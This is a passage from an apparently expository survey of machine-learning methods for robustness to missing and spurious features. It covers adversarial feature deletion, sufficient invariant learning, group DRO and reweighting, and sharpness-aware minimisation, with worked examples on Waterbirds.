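The best K was smaller than the number of pixels deleted. In distinguishing 4s from 7s with 50 pixels deleted at random, performance improved up to K = 25, presumably because random deletions do less harm than deliberate ones. The adversary's deletions were much more damaging. After it removed 50 pixels from a 9, the image looked very much like a 7.

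K was chosen using a separate set of images with the same number of deleted pixels as the test set. The SVM's settings were chosen the same way, so the comparison is fair, but someone training a classifier for real use may not know how many features will be missing.

The quadratic penalty ‖w‖² still allows a large weight on one input if the other weights are small. *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features* (Dekel, Shamir and Xiao, 2009) replaces this penalty with a cap on the size of every weight, which spreads the weight over more inputs. If the cap is 0.25 and every input is +1 or −1, a margin of 1 requires at least four inputs. The paper also gives each input a value and lets the adversary delete any set of inputs whose total value stays within a budget. The training problem becomes a linear program, which is exact if every value is 0 or 1 and approximate otherwise.

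One of their experiments resembles the problem of the bird's feet. They made 1,000 examples with 20 ordinary inputs, flipped a fifth of the labels at random, and then added two inputs that each copied the final label. Either copy was enough for perfect accuracy. When they deleted one copy from the test examples, the SVM and their method both made no errors. When they deleted both, the SVM's error rose to 47.7 per cent, close to guessing, because it had put nearly all its weight on the copies. Their method's error was 22 per cent, slightly above the 20 per cent that the flipped labels make unavoidable.

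This result depended on prior knowledge, because Dekel and colleagues had given each copy ten times the value of an ordinary input and set the budget so that the adversary could delete both. On real data, their method clearly beat an updated version of Globerson and Roweis's on two sets of digits, but the two methods performed about equally on spam and breast tumour measurements. Dekel and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy, since an image has many pixels that can replace one another.

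**Random blanking.** The worst case may also be too pessimistic. van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, train on randomly blanked inputs instead. Rather than create many damaged copies of each example, they compute the average loss over all possible copies directly. Suppose that each input disappears with probability q and that the surviving inputs are scaled up by 1/(1 − q) to keep the average unchanged. For a linear model with squared loss, the average loss is then

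(w·x − y)² + (q / (1 − q)) · Σⱼ wⱼ²xⱼ²

The second term is smaller when the weight is spread across more inputs. If three inputs all equal 1 and the target is 1, a weight of 1 on a single input and a weight of ⅓ on each input both fit perfectly. With q = 0.5, the second term is 1 for the single input and ⅓ for the three inputs. Random blanking therefore favors a model that uses all three redundant inputs over a model that uses only one.

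Van der Maaten and colleagues trained linear classifiers on all 60,000 MNIST training digits and blanked pixels at random in the test images. With half the pixels blanked, their method improved on ordinary training by 40 to 60 per cent, depending on the loss function. With the logistic loss, it also beat Globerson and Roweis's method at every level of deletion. The choice of loss does not explain this, because under ordinary training the hinge loss, which Globerson and Roweis used, did better on these digits than the other losses. However, the test deletions were random, which favoured a method trained on random deletions. As in the earlier digit test, the settings were chosen using images with the same share of missing pixels as the test set.

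### Why a bird's feet are harder to delete

All three methods require knowing what to delete. Setting a column of a table to zero simulates a missing measurement, but no fixed set of pixels can be zeroed to remove the feet from photographs, because the feet cover different pixels in each one.

Deleting scattered pixels is a poor substitute for deleting whole features. If a beak covers 100 pixels and each pixel disappears with probability 0.5, the chance that the whole beak disappears is about one in 10³⁰. In nearly every damaged copy, around half of the beak's pixels survive and its outline is still recognisable, so a network can learn to tolerate the damage without learning to use any other feature.

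The adversarial method has a further problem with deep networks. The formula for s works because a linear margin is a sum, so each input contributes independently of the others. In a deep network, the effect of deleting one pixel depends on the pixels around it, so the K most harmful deletions are not the K largest terms of a sum.

Since the last layer of most networks is linear, one could delete numbers from the encoder's output instead of pixels. But the encoder may not represent the feet, beak and tail with separate numbers. If every number responds to the feet, a classifier that tolerates the loss of any half of the numbers may still depend entirely on the feet, because hiding them would change all the numbers at once.

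Occlusion also puts something else in place of the hidden feature. A deleted input contributes zero to a linear classifier, but water or reeds in front of a bird's feet have their own colours and textures, which can push the prediction either way. Dekel and colleagues studied a version of this problem by replacing inputs with random noise instead of zeros. On the tumour data, which have only ten inputs, the robust methods then did no better than the SVM, although they had beaten it when the inputs were set to zero.

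To hide the feet realistically, someone would have to mark them in each training image and paint something plausible over them. Marking the feet, beak and tail in the 4,795 Waterbirds training images would take up to 14,385 outlines. Someone would also have to decide which parts of a bird count as invariant features, which is often what researchers hoped the network would learn.

### The definition of sufficient invariant learning

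Kim and colleagues keep the aim of the older work but state it in terms of features inside the input. In a 2022 preprint, they described the aim in words, as learning a sufficiently diverse set of invariant features. They gave formal definitions in the version presented at CVPR 2025, a computer vision conference.

The invariant mechanism described earlier may use a single feature, and it only has to reach the lowest worst-case risk in the training environments.

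Sufficient invariant learning (SIL) adds a demand on the classifier. The network as a whole must again minimise the worst risk, this time over all environments, including ones that do not appear in training. In addition, its classifier h must be one that minimises

maxₑ max_S E[ℓ(h(Z_S), Yₑ)]

where S is a subset of the invariant features and Z_S is the list of features in it. In words, Kim and colleagues take the classifier's loss for each environment and each subset, find the largest of these losses, and ask for a classifier that makes it as small as possible.

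When S contains only the beak, a feet-only classifier has to guess. A classifier that uses any visible sign of a waterbird classifies the bird correctly from the feet, the beak or the tail alone, so its largest loss is close to zero. The second classifier is therefore better under the definition, even though both are perfect on the training images.

The subsets must not include the empty one. If no feature is visible, every classifier has to guess, and the loss from guessing would usually be the largest, whatever the classifier did with the other subsets. Kim and colleagues do not state this in their definition, but their appendix lists the subsets by size, starting at one.

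SIL is close to Globerson and Roweis's second adversary, which must delete the same inputs from every example. The maximum over subsets is outside the average over examples, so each S hides the same features in every image. In a real collection, some photographs show the feet and others show only the tail. If what is hidden has nothing to do with the bird, the loss on such a collection is a weighted average of the losses for the different subsets, so the maximum is an upper bound on it. The bound can fail if what is hidden depends on the bird, for instance if water tends to hide the feet of the species whose beaks are hard to classify.

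The definition also doesn't specify what value replaces a missing feature. Globerson and Roweis use zero. Zero is neutral if a network codes webbed feet as +1 and other feet as −1, but if it codes them as 1 and 0, zero means "not webbed" and counts as evidence for a landbird. The same classifier's worst loss can therefore depend on the coding.

Kim and colleagues also assume that the encoder has already learned to represent the features. The maximum over subsets is a condition only on the classifier, which cannot use a beak that the encoder does not represent. This assumption is plausible in some cases, since a new last layer recovered much of the information about the neglected photograph in Springer and colleagues' experiment, but it needs to be checked for each network.

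### From every subset to single features

Three features have seven non-empty subsets, and ten have 1,023. Computing the worst loss directly would require images for each subset with all the other features hidden. Kim and colleagues say the cost of such images is the main obstacle to SIL. Their training method, ASGDRO, doesn't use them and searches for flat minima instead.

They also simplify the definition. In the appendix, Kim and colleagues argue that the largest loss over all subsets is equal to the largest loss over single features:

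max_S E[ℓ(h(Z_S), Yₑ)] = maxᵢ E[ℓ(h(Zᵢ), Yₑ)]

This leaves three cases to consider instead of seven, or ten instead of 1,023. The argument starts from the fact that a larger subset is at least as likely to contain a visible feature as a smaller one. But the equation is about losses, so Kim and colleagues also assume that observing additional invariant features does not make the classifier worse. Under that assumption, the loss for feet and beak together is no larger than the loss for the feet alone, and the same holds for every larger subset, so the largest loss must be for a single feature.

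The assumption would be safe if a separate classifier were fitted to each subset. The best predictor using the feet and the beak does at least as well as the best predictor using only the feet, because it can give the beak no weight. But SIL requires one classifier that handles every subset, and a fixed classifier may not combine its features well.

### When extra features do harm

A small calculation, which is not in Kim and colleagues' paper, shows what can go wrong. It uses the same linear setting as their main theorem: each invariant feature equals 1, the target is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. Take three features and give each the same weight w. A hidden feature counts as zero. If k features are visible, the prediction is kw and the loss is

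½(1 − kw)²

| Weight on each feature | One visible | Two visible | Three visible | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓ | 0.222 | 0.056 | 0 | 0.222 |
| ½ | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

With weights of ⅓, the prediction is exact when all three features are visible and too low when some are hidden. Weights of ½ give the smallest worst-case loss, because the prediction is too low by 0.5 with one feature and too high by 0.5 with three. Weights of 1 are best under the simplified definition, which considers only single features. The resulting classifier is exact with one visible feature but predicts 3 with all three, making it the worst classifier in the table.

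The problem goes away if the weights must be non-negative and add up to 1. The prediction then rises towards the target as more features become visible and never overshoots, so extra features cannot make it worse. The best choice under this restriction is ⅓ for each weight. The restriction is natural if the classifier has to fit its training images exactly and all of them show every feature. It comes from the training data, since requiring the classifier to do well on every subset would on its own favour weights of ½.

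Overshooting matters less in classification. If the classifier predicts "waterbird" whenever the output is positive, all three weights in the table give the right answer for every non-empty subset. The hinge loss does not penalise a large margin either.

Extra features of unequal quality can still make a classifier less accurate. Suppose the beak points to the right class in 95 per cent of images and the feet and tail in 60 per cent each, all independently, and the classifier takes a majority vote. It is right 95 per cent of the time when only the beak is visible, but only 81.6 per cent of the time when all three are visible, because the feet and tail can outvote the beak. The assumption that additional features do no harm is false here, but the simplified definition still gives the right maximum, because the lowest accuracy on any subset is the 60 per cent from the feet or the tail alone.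 The simplification can thus remain correct in some cases where the assumption behind it fails, though not in the case shown in the table.

### When part of an invariant set is not invariant

The sum Y = Z₁ + Z₂ has already served as a counterexample to Kim and colleagues' claim that any subset of the invariant features is itself invariant. A further calculation, also separate from their paper, shows exactly when the claim fails for this sum. In environment e, the expected label given Z₁ alone is

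Eₑ[Y | Z₁] = Z₁ + Eₑ[Z₂ | Z₁]

Z₁ alone is invariant only if the last term is the same in every environment, which the definition of an invariant set does not require.

A shift in the average of Z₂ is enough to break the condition, as in the earlier example, but the condition can also fail when the average stays the same. Suppose both variables average zero, and the expected value of Z₂ given Z₁ is Z₁ in one environment and −Z₁ in the other. The expected label given Z₁ is then 2Z₁ in the first environment and 0 in the second. Without Z₂, Z₁ behaves like a spurious feature, since its correlation with the label depends on the environment.

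Medical data could easily have this structure. For example, a disease might affect 20 per cent of smokers under 60 and 40 per cent of older smokers in every hospital. Age and smoking together are then invariant. But if a quarter of the smokers at one hospital are over 60, and three quarters at another, the overall rates among smokers are 25 and 35 per cent. Without the patient's age, no single prediction for smokers is correct at both hospitals.

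The claim holds when each feature determines the label by itself, as in the bird example. Kim and colleagues' definition of an invariant mechanism also excludes the problem cases, because a model that uses only Z₁ does not reach the lowest possible risk in training. The definition of SIL does not exclude them, because its maximum is taken over all subsets. In the hospital example, that maximum includes the loss from predicting without the patient's age, which training cannot reduce to the full model's loss.

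### How many features are enough?

Kim and colleagues never give a number or a threshold for "sufficient". In statistics, a quantity is sufficient if it contains all the information in the data about what one wants to know. That cannot be the meaning here, because the feet alone determine the bird's label and so would meet that standard. Read literally, the definition of SIL is much stricter, since it requires testing the classifier on every invariant feature by itself, not just on enough of them.

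In another respect the definition is too lenient, because a maximum depends only on the worst case. Suppose the feet and beak each determine the label, but even the best classifier gets 40 per cent of birds wrong from the tail alone. The largest error rate is then at least 40 per cent. A classifier that is always right from the beak and one that is wrong 40 per cent of the time from the beak can both have this largest error rate, so the maximum does not distinguish between them.

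A useless feature makes this worse. As Cheng and Li pointed out, a property of the image can be stable across environments but unrelated to the label. If the share of waterbirds is the same in every environment, such a property satisfies the invariance condition. Any classifier given only this property has to guess, so the largest loss is at least the loss from guessing. The feet-only classifier, which guesses when given only the beak, then does as well on this measure as a classifier that uses all the features. The definition therefore works as intended only if we first restrict the invariant features to those that predict the label well by themselves.

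What counts as one feature also matters. A beak's length, curve and colour could count as three features, and the classifier would then have to recognise a waterbird from the colour of its beak alone. The definition takes the list of features as given, but the result depends on how that list is drawn up.

The number of features a model needs in practice depends on the test images. In the earlier example, where each feature was hidden in 40 per cent of images independently of the others, a model would need five features to reach 99 per cent accuracy. If each were hidden in only 10 per cent of images, it would need only two. The older methods at least make this dependence explicit: Globerson and Roweis choose K, Dekel and colleagues choose a budget, and van der Maaten and colleagues choose the probability q. SIL has no such quantity, and treats a subset that almost never occurs the same as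 one that occurs in half of all images.

Testing SIL on real photographs would require settling these questions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks need only a few labelled attributes, while a benchmark for SIL would need detailed annotations of many invariant features. They leave such a benchmark to future work and use synthetic coloured digits with two known invariant features, colour and shape.

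## How does group DRO work, and what does it leave open?

Kim and colleagues based their training method for SIL on group DRO, which deals with spurious features rather than hidden ones. Earlier researchers had used group DRO for changes in the mix of labels or data sources. Sagawa and colleagues studied how it behaves in networks large enough to fit all their training data.

### The objective

Let Rᵢ(f) be the average training loss of a model f on group i. Group DRO looks for the model whose worst group has the lowest loss:

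min_f maxᵢ Rᵢ(f)

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) means choosing a collection of possible test distributions and minimising the highest expected loss on any of them. Sagawa and colleagues use every mixture of the training groups. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, and it is enough to minimise the largest group loss. Other versions of DRO use every distribution within a certain distance of the training data. Sagawa and colleagues warn that this can make a model too pessimistic, because many of those distributions are implausible.

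The group DRO objective penalises a model for relying on the background in Waterbirds. A rule that uses only the background has an average training error of 5 per cent but a worst-group error of 100 per cent. Random guessing has an error of 50 per cent in every group, so its worst-group error is lower even though its average error is much higher.

The same holds for a model that uses both the bird and the background. Suppose the bird contributes 1 to the margin of every image, and the background adds b if it matches the bird and subtracts b if it does not. The margin is 1 + b for the 95 per cent of images that match and 1 − b for the rest. The average cross-entropy loss is lowest at b ≈ 2.17, where the mismatched images have a margin of −1.17, so the model misclassifies them all. The worst-group loss is lowest at b = 0, since any other value reduces the margin in at least one group.

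### The algorithm

Training on only the worst group at each step would be the obvious way to minimise the maximum, but Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier algorithm of this kind unstable in some settings. Their algorithm gives each group a weight qᵢ and changes the weights gradually. The weights start equal and always add up to 1. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, write the update as

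qᵢ ← qᵢ · exp(η · Rᵢ(f)) / Σⱼ qⱼ · exp(η · Rⱼ(f))

where η is a step size. The model's parameters then take a gradient step on the weighted loss Σᵢ qᵢRᵢ(f), and the process repeats.

If two groups have losses of 0.2 and 1.0, equal starting weights and η = 1, the update multiplies their weights of 0.5 by e^0.2 ≈ 1.22 and e^1.0 ≈ 2.72, which gives 0.61 and 1.36. Dividing by their sum gives new weights of about 0.31 and 0.69, so the second group now has more than twice as much influence on the gradient as the first. If the losses stayed the same, another update would give 0.17 and 0.83. If the losses became equal, both weights would grow by the same factor, so after normalisation they would stay at their current values rather than return to 0.5.

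At each step, Sagawa and colleagues' own version picks a group at random, draws an example from it, and uses the loss on that example to update the group's weight. This adds less than 5 per cent to the running time of ordinary training. They prove that the error in the worst-case objective shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps, but only for convex losses, where any local minimum is also a global minimum. A neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters, so the proof does not cover it.

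Rare examples gain influence even before the group weights change. With four equal group weights, each of the 56 waterbirds on land has a weight of 0.25/56, and each of the roughly 3,500 landbirds on land has about 0.25/3,500. One image from the small group therefore counts about 62 times as much as one from the large group, whereas ERM weights them equally.

### Why group DRO needs regularisation

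A network can defeat this reweighting by memorising the rare examples. In Waterbirds, it could use the background for most images and memorise the 240 birds on the wrong background. Its training loss would then be close to zero in every group, but it would still fail on new birds in unusual places.

Sagawa and colleagues tested whether this happens on three datasets: Waterbirds; CelebA, celebrity photographs in which blond hair is correlated with being female; and MultiNLI, sentence pairs in which words such as "never" are correlated with contradiction. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on the images and BERT, a language model, on the sentences. The table gives their worst-group test accuracy in per cent. For the last row, they searched over settings separately for each method and chose the best model on validation data.

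| Training | Waterbirds: ERM | Waterbirds: group DRO | CelebA: ERM | CelebA: group DRO | MultiNLI: ERM | MultiNLI: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |
| Tuned separately | 63.7 | 91.4 | 47.8 | 88.9 | 66.4 | 77.7 |

With standard settings, group DRO and ERM both fitted at least 99 per cent of the training examples in every group. Group DRO did no better than ERM on CelebA and barely better on MultiNLI, but it was 17 points ahead on Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues nevertheless describe the two methods as similar with these settings.

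They then made it harder for the networks to fit every example. On Waterbirds, they raised the coefficient of the penalty on squared weights from 0.0001 to 1. Neither method could then fit every example, so the objective determined which errors remained. ERM's accuracy on its worst training group fell to 35.7 per cent, while group DRO's stayed at 97.5 per cent. Early stopping had a similar effect. The stronger weight penalty did not help BERT, so there is no MultiNLI result for that setting.

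The middle rows exaggerate group DRO's advantage, because strong regularisation hurts ERM on the rare groups. Comparing the separately tuned models is fairer, and group DRO led by 28 points on Waterbirds, 41 on CelebA and 11 on MultiNLI in that comparison. Its average accuracy was 1.4 to 3.5 points lower than ERM's. Some loss is expected, since a spurious feature is useful on data that resemble the training set. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves such a trade-off for regression.

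Even with a strong penalty, the smallest Waterbirds group had a gap of 15.4 points between training and test accuracy, compared with 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√nᵢ to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where nᵢ is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant to tune. At C = 2, the best value on their validation data, this adds 0.27 to the loss of the group of 56 images and 0.03 to that of the group of roughly 3,500, so training still favours the small group when the raw losses are equal. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent on Waterbirds, but only from 86.7 to 87.8 on CelebA.

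Fixed weights are a simpler alternative. When Sagawa and colleagues sampled every group equally often, with the same tuning, worst-group accuracy was 88.0 per cent on Waterbirds and 83.3 per cent on CelebA, not far below group DRO. On MultiNLI it was 64.8 per cent, worse than ERM. Some groups are harder to fit than others, so their losses can differ even when their weights are equal.

### Do the weights matter once a network fits its data?

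The need for regularisation raises doubt about methods that reweight training examples. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) tested fixed example weights in ratios of up to 256 to 1. The weights had a clear effect early in training, but for most ratios the effect disappeared after enough passes through the data. Penalising the squares of the model's parameters restored part of the effect, while dropout, another common regulariser, did not.

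Zhai and colleagues extended this criticism to methods whose weights change during training, including group DRO. Their argument is simplest for a linear model with more parameters than examples, trained with squared loss. Each gradient step adds a multiple of each training input to the parameters. The sample weights affect the size of these multiples, but not the directions in which the parameters can move. If the inputs are linearly independent, training can reach only one set of parameters that fits every example exactly.

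For example, take the inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), each with a target of 1, and start all three parameters at zero. The final parameters must have the form a·(1, 0, 1) + b·(0, 1, 1). Fitting both targets requires 2a + b = 1 and a + 2b = 1, so a = b = ⅓ and the parameters are (⅓, ⅓, ⅔). The sample weights do not appear in these equations, so a weight of 100 on the first example would make the model fit it sooner but would not change the final model.

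Zhai and colleagues confirmed this with a linear model trained on five images of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1. ERM, fixed sample weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. They also prove that ERM and reweighting give nearly the same predictions in very wide networks trained with squared loss, if the sample weights settle at positive values. A penalty on the model's weights changes this only if it is strong enough to noticeably reduce the fit to the training data, which agrees with Sagawa and colleagues' experiments.

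With cross-entropy, the parameters keep growing instead of converging. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explain in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* why fixed weights lose their effect in this case too. A linear classifier that can separate the classes tends towards the boundary with the largest margin to its closest examples. Giving an example a weight of 3 is like including it three times, and duplicates do not move that boundary.

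These theorems cover linear models and very wide networks after unlimited training. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting with early stopping can beat ERM on some easier tasks, but they point to benchmark studies, including WILDS, in which reweighting brought no significant improvement in realistic applications. But many of the WILDS tests use data from new hospitals or cameras, which need not be mixtures of the training groups. Poor results there could reflect the limits of group DRO's objective as well as its weights losing their effect during training.

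Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that importance weighting fails in these classifiers because of the shape of the cross-entropy loss rather than the size of the network. At a large margin m, this loss is close to e⁻ᵐ. Multiplying it by a weight w has the same effect as lowering the margin by log w, because w·e⁻ᵐ = e^−(m − log w).

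Suppose two examples depend on separate parameters and one has eight times the weight of the other. Under gradient descent with cross-entropy, the heavier example's margin ends up larger by log 8 ≈ 2.1. The position of the boundary depends on the ratio of the margins, so this difference matters when they are 2 and 4.1 but hardly at all when they are 1,000 and 1,002.1. If the loss instead falls as 1/m, where m is the margin, the ratio becomes the cube root of 8, which is 2, and stays there however long training continues.

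Wang and colleagues proposed losses with this slower decline. In a linear problem where one class is τ times as common as the other, they prove that weighting the rarer class by about τ³, rather than the usual τ, can bring the test error close to zero. In the same problem, the maximum-margin boundary can have a test error of at least 1/8.

They also trained a ResNet-50 on 2 per cent of CelebA, with only 33 images in the smallest group, until it fitted every training image. Their reweighted loss gave significantly higher test accuracy than reweighted cross-entropy. When combined with group DRO, its worst-group accuracy was 8 points higher than that of a competing loss designed for unbalanced groups. These results show that weighting the training examples can still affect a network that fits all of them, although the CelebA test set had only 180 images per group.

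Another option is to remove examples from the large groups. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) found that this gave low error on the minority groups in very large models, where upweighting those groups failed. Unlike reweighting, removal changes which examples the network has to fit. But it can discard most of the training data. Reducing every Waterbirds group to 56 images would leave 224 of the original 4,795.

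The criticism therefore applies most strongly to group DRO trained for a long time with cross-entropy and weak regularisation. Sagawa and colleagues avoided those conditions in their tuned models, which improved worst-group accuracy on all three datasets.

### When the groups are unknown or tiny

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. For CelebA, this means knowing the hair colour and sex of the person in each of 162,770 photographs. Researchers also need these labels in the validation data to choose settings by worst-group accuracy, though the model does not need them at test time. Researchers have to know in advance which spurious feature to label.

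Just Train Twice needs no group labels for the training data. It first trains a weak model, then trains a second one with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. In Waterbirds, the first model would probably misclassify many of the birds on the wrong background, so its errors would partly stand in for the missing labels. But a mislabelled bird would also look like an error and get more weight. DRO over all distributions near the training data needs no group labels either, and it carries a similar risk because it gives more weight to examples with high losses. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) presents a new DRO variant ("ambiguity set" is another name for the collection of possible test distributions).

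In a recent comparison, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested group DRO with very few minority examples. They used five image datasets, two of them medical, and made small versions of four, with 800 training and 200 validation images. In one version, the spurious feature agreed with the label 98 per cent of the time, which left eight training images and two validation images in each minority group. With two validation images, measured accuracy on a minority group can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent, so it is a poor guide to which settings are best.

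Delzer and Bender ran group DRO once with the true group labels and once with labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis, which clusters images by which pixels influenced the network's decision. Spectral Relevance Analysis had trouble with complex features and very small groups. Methods that used explanations of the network's decisions generally did better than group DRO and the other conventional baseline. Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. It edits images to change the network's prediction, has a teacher check whether the true class has changed, and adds the misleading cases to the training set. It needs a reliable teacher but no group labels, and in large experiments the teacher can be a second model.

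These results are compatible with Sagawa and colleagues' scores, because the smallest CelebA group in that study had 1,387 training images. Delzer and Bender also applied group DRO to a network that was already biased, whereas researchers normally use it from the start of training on the task. They still describe it as a method many regard as state of the art. Group DRO remains a strong choice when the relevant groups are labelled and each contains enough examples, but their study gives good reason not to rely on it when a group has only a handful.

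### Equal losses in every group

Group DRO does not solve the problem of hidden features, even with good group labels and careful regularisation. Suppose the feet-only model and one that also uses the beak and tail both have a loss of 0.01 in each of the four Waterbirds groups. They then have the same group DRO objective value, whatever the group weights, because any weighted average of four losses of 0.01 is also 0.01. The same is true of any two invariant mechanisms with equal losses in every group.

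Group DRO's guarantee covers mixtures of the training groups. If the feet are visible in every training photograph, they are also visible in every such mixture. A test set of birds with hidden feet is therefore not one of these mixtures, and the worst-case loss gives no information about performance on it.

Just Train Twice has the same limitation here. The feet-only model gets every training image right, so it makes no errors that could reveal its dependence on the feet.

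More detailed groups could help if the training set contained some birds with hidden feet, though someone would have to find and label those images first. If such birds were rare but formed their own groups, the feet-only model would still have a low average error, but it would have to guess on those birds, so its worst-group error would be about 50 per cent. Group DRO would then favour a model that could also use the beak or tail, unless the network could memorise the rare images instead.

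The regularisation that group DRO needs may affect which of several equally good solutions the network learns, but it doesn't reliably favour those that use more features. In a linear model, a penalty on squared weights favours spreading the weight over several equally useful features, much as random blanking does. In a deep network, recognising a beak may require large weights in earlier layers, and the penalty could then favour using the feet alone. Early stopping also gives the network less time to learn the harder features.

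Kim and colleagues illustrate the problem with a constructed loss surface for two environments and two invariant mechanisms. In one version, the second environment's loss rises steeply as the parameters move towards one of the mechanisms. Group DRO still converges to that mechanism, because its objective depends on the loss at the current parameters, not on how steeply the loss rises around them.

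## Do flat minima make a network use more features?

Some methods, unlike group DRO, search for flat minima, where the loss is low and rises slowly as the parameters move in any direction. Kim and colleagues expect models at flat minima to use more features. Their method uses sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) and its adaptive version (ASAM), which other researchers developed to improve ordinary test accuracy.

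### Sharpness and SAM

Let L(w) be the training loss at parameters w, and let ε be a small change to the parameters, of length ‖ε‖. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, define sharpness as the largest rise in the loss within a distance ρ:

max L(w + ε) − L(w), over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

At a minimum of the loss, moving the weights a distance ρ in the direction of greatest curvature raises the loss by about ½λρ², where λ is the curvature in that direction. In one image network, Foret and colleagues measured a λ of about 24 after ordinary training and 1.0 after training with SAM. At ρ = 0.05, their usual choice, the loss would rise by 0.03 after ordinary training and by 0.001 after SAM.

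SAM minimises the highest loss in the neighbourhood, max L(w + ε), together with a penalty on squared weights. Finding that maximum exactly would be slow, so Foret and colleagues use a first-order approximation:

L(w + ε) ≈ L(w) + ε · ∇L(w)

Among all changes of length ρ, the one that points along the gradient makes the right-hand side largest. Each update therefore has two steps:

1. Move uphill to w + ε̂, where ε̂ = ρ · ∇L(w) / ‖∇L(w)‖.
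2. Compute the gradient there and apply it to the original parameters: w ← w − η · ∇L(w + ε̂), where η is the step size.

The exact derivative has another term because ε̂ depends on w. Foret and colleagues drop this term to save time. To their surprise, keeping it made the results worse in an initial experiment.

For example, the loss ½(w₁² + 10w₂²) has gradient (1, 1) at the point (1, 0.1), so ordinary gradient descent would move both parameters by the same amount. With ρ = 0.1, SAM first steps uphill to about (1.07, 0.17), where the gradient is (1.07, 1.71). It then moves w₂ about 60 per cent further than w₁, because the loss curves more sharply in w₂.

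Each SAM update needs two gradient computations, so Foret and colleagues gave ordinary training twice as many passes through the data. SAM still did better in nearly all their tests. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, it reduced one network's error from 2.2 to 1.6 per cent. When they randomly changed 80 per cent of the training labels, a smaller network trained with SAM reached 77.9 per cent accuracy on correctly labelled test images, compared with 26.2 per cent under ordinary training.

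The test images in these experiments came from the same source as the training images, and the theory behind SAM assumes this too. Foret and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the risk is at most the highest training loss in the neighbourhood plus a term that grows with ‖w‖²/ρ². If every training photograph shows a bird's feet, this bound does not cover photographs that hide them.

Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, give a bound that does allow for a different test distribution. It covers models trained on altered copies of their images, and it includes a term for the largest difference between the probabilities that the training and test distributions give to any one event. If no training photograph hides the feet but 40 per cent of test photographs do, this term is at least 0.4, so the bound cannot guarantee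 an error rate below 40 per cent. The feet-only model in the earlier example already has an error rate of 20 per cent. A flatter minimum does not reduce this term, so the bound gives no reason to expect SAM to help with hidden features.

### Rescaled layers and ASAM

A known defect of sharpness is that it can change when the network's function does not. Suppose a network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. Tripling w₁ and dividing w₂ by three leaves every output the same. If the input and target are both 1, the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², which is zero at both (1, 1) and (3, ⅓). But with ρ = 0.1, the sharpness is 0.011 at the first point and 0.046 at the second.

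Networks with ReLU units allow the same rescaling, because a unit with larger incoming weights and proportionally smaller outgoing weights has the same effect on the output. In *ASAM*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021) credit this observation to Dinh and colleagues (2017). Two networks can therefore make identical predictions but have arbitrarily different sharpness.

ASAM measures each change relative to the size of the parameter it affects. The condition ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ becomes

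‖ε / |w|‖ ≤ ρ

where the division is separate for each parameter. In the example, let δ₁ and δ₂ be the relative changes in w₁ and w₂. The loss after the change is ½((1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂)w₁w₂ − 1)², which depends only on the product w₁w₂. Adaptive sharpness is therefore 0.011 at both points. Kwon and colleagues prove that it stays the same under any rescaling of the parameters that leaves the loss unchanged.

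The uphill step changes accordingly. *SAMSON* (2022), which proposes a further variant, writes it as

ε̂ = ρ · w²∇L(w) / ‖w∇L(w)‖

with the products again taken parameter by parameter. If two parameters have the same gradient and one is twice as large, it moves four times as far. A parameter of zero would not move at all, although in practice Kwon and colleagues add a small constant to each parameter's size for stability.

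They also tested how well each measure tracks the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's expected loss and its training loss. Across networks trained with different batch sizes, learning rates, weight decay and dropout, the rank correlation with the gap was 0.17 for sharpness and 0.64 for adaptive sharpness. But when only the dropout rate varied, both correlations were close to zero.

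### Weight averaging

Another way to reach flat minima is to take ordinary gradient steps and average the parameters during training. Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021) adapted this to domain generalisation in *SWAD*. Earlier methods typically sampled the parameters once per pass through the data, while SWAD adds them to the average after every step. It averages from when the validation loss stops improving until that loss begins to rise, which keeps overfitted parameters out of the average.

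Averaging the parameters over a training run helps when the run moves around within a wide, flat minimum. Suppose the loss is zero as long as a parameter lies between −1 and 1, and rises steeply outside that range. A run that stops at 0.9 has found a minimum, but increasing the parameter by 0.2 would raise the loss. If the run spent as much time near −0.9 as near 0.9, the average is close to 0, where the parameter can change by almost 1 in either direction and the loss stays at zero.

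In a linear model, averaging weights over a training run cannot introduce a feature that the run never used, because if the weight on the beak is zero at every step, it is also zero in the average. SWAD is therefore a useful comparison with SAM, since it is designed to reach flat minima without changing the gradient steps that determine which features a network learns.

### A task with an easy and a hard feature

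Springer and colleagues propose an explanation for how SAM could make a network learn more features that doesn't rely on flatness. They built a task in which each input has four numbers. The first two give a point on a straight line, and the class determines which side of the origin the point is on. The last two give a point on one of two intertwined spirals, one for each class. Winding the spirals more tightly makes this feature harder to learn. Either feature alone determines the label.

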